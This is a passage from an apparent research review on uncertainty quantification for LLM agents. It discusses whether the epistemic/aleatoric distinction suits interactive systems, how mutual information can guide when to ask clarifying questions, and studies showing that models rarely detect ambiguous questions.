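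Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, argue from such cases that dividing uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts doesn't suit interactive systems. Given only the conversation so far, the uncertainty about the president question is aleatoric because it can't be reduced. But the system can reduce it by asking which country the user means, which makes it epistemic. If the system decides to stop asking, the uncertainty becomes aleatoric again until the system finds another question. Kirchhof and colleagues cite an earlier argument from engineering that the two terms only express which uncertainties someone intends to reduce.

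One reply is to specify where the information that reduces the uncertainty would come from, as Bickford Smith and colleagues do for training data. For the president question, asking the user is expected to remove 0.693 nats and more training would remove none, and both figures are well defined whatever the uncertainty is called. The mutual information that Hou and colleagues compute is the expected drop in entropy when the user chooses a clarification, provided the user picks each one as often as the clarification model generates it. A system could ask whenever this drop justifies the trouble to the user, much as the robot of Bıyık and colleagues stops asking when the burden of another question outweighs the information it is expected to provide.

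Kirchhof and colleagues suggest using estimated mutual information to choose follow-up questions, and they agree that the two terms remain useful during training, particularly for deciding which labels to request. They add that entropy doesn't capture whether the user knows the missing information or might give up after too many questions. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) also calls for research to move from single questions to interactive systems, and notes a lack of detailed benchmarks for them.

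The available tests give little reason to think that current scores can identify when a model should ask for clarification. *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, by Shi, Castellucci and colleagues, reports that in earlier work, prompting a model to detect unclear questions mostly did no better than guessing. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) reports a more encouraging result from sampling ten answers per question, clarifying the questions with high uncertainty and sampling again. Uncertainty fell most for questions classified as unclear, from 1.87 to 1.18 with one 8-billion-parameter model, and least for those classified as knowledge gaps.

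That procedure examines only questions on which the model's answers already vary. According to *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), models often settle on one reading of an unclear question and answer it confidently. Their uncertainty scores were lower on these questions than on ones they answered wrongly, and they almost never asked for clarification. Sampling more answers doesn't help if every answer assumes the same country. Some models did better when they had to state their uncertainty in words, so a model may be able to recognize an unclear request even when its sampled answers all agree.
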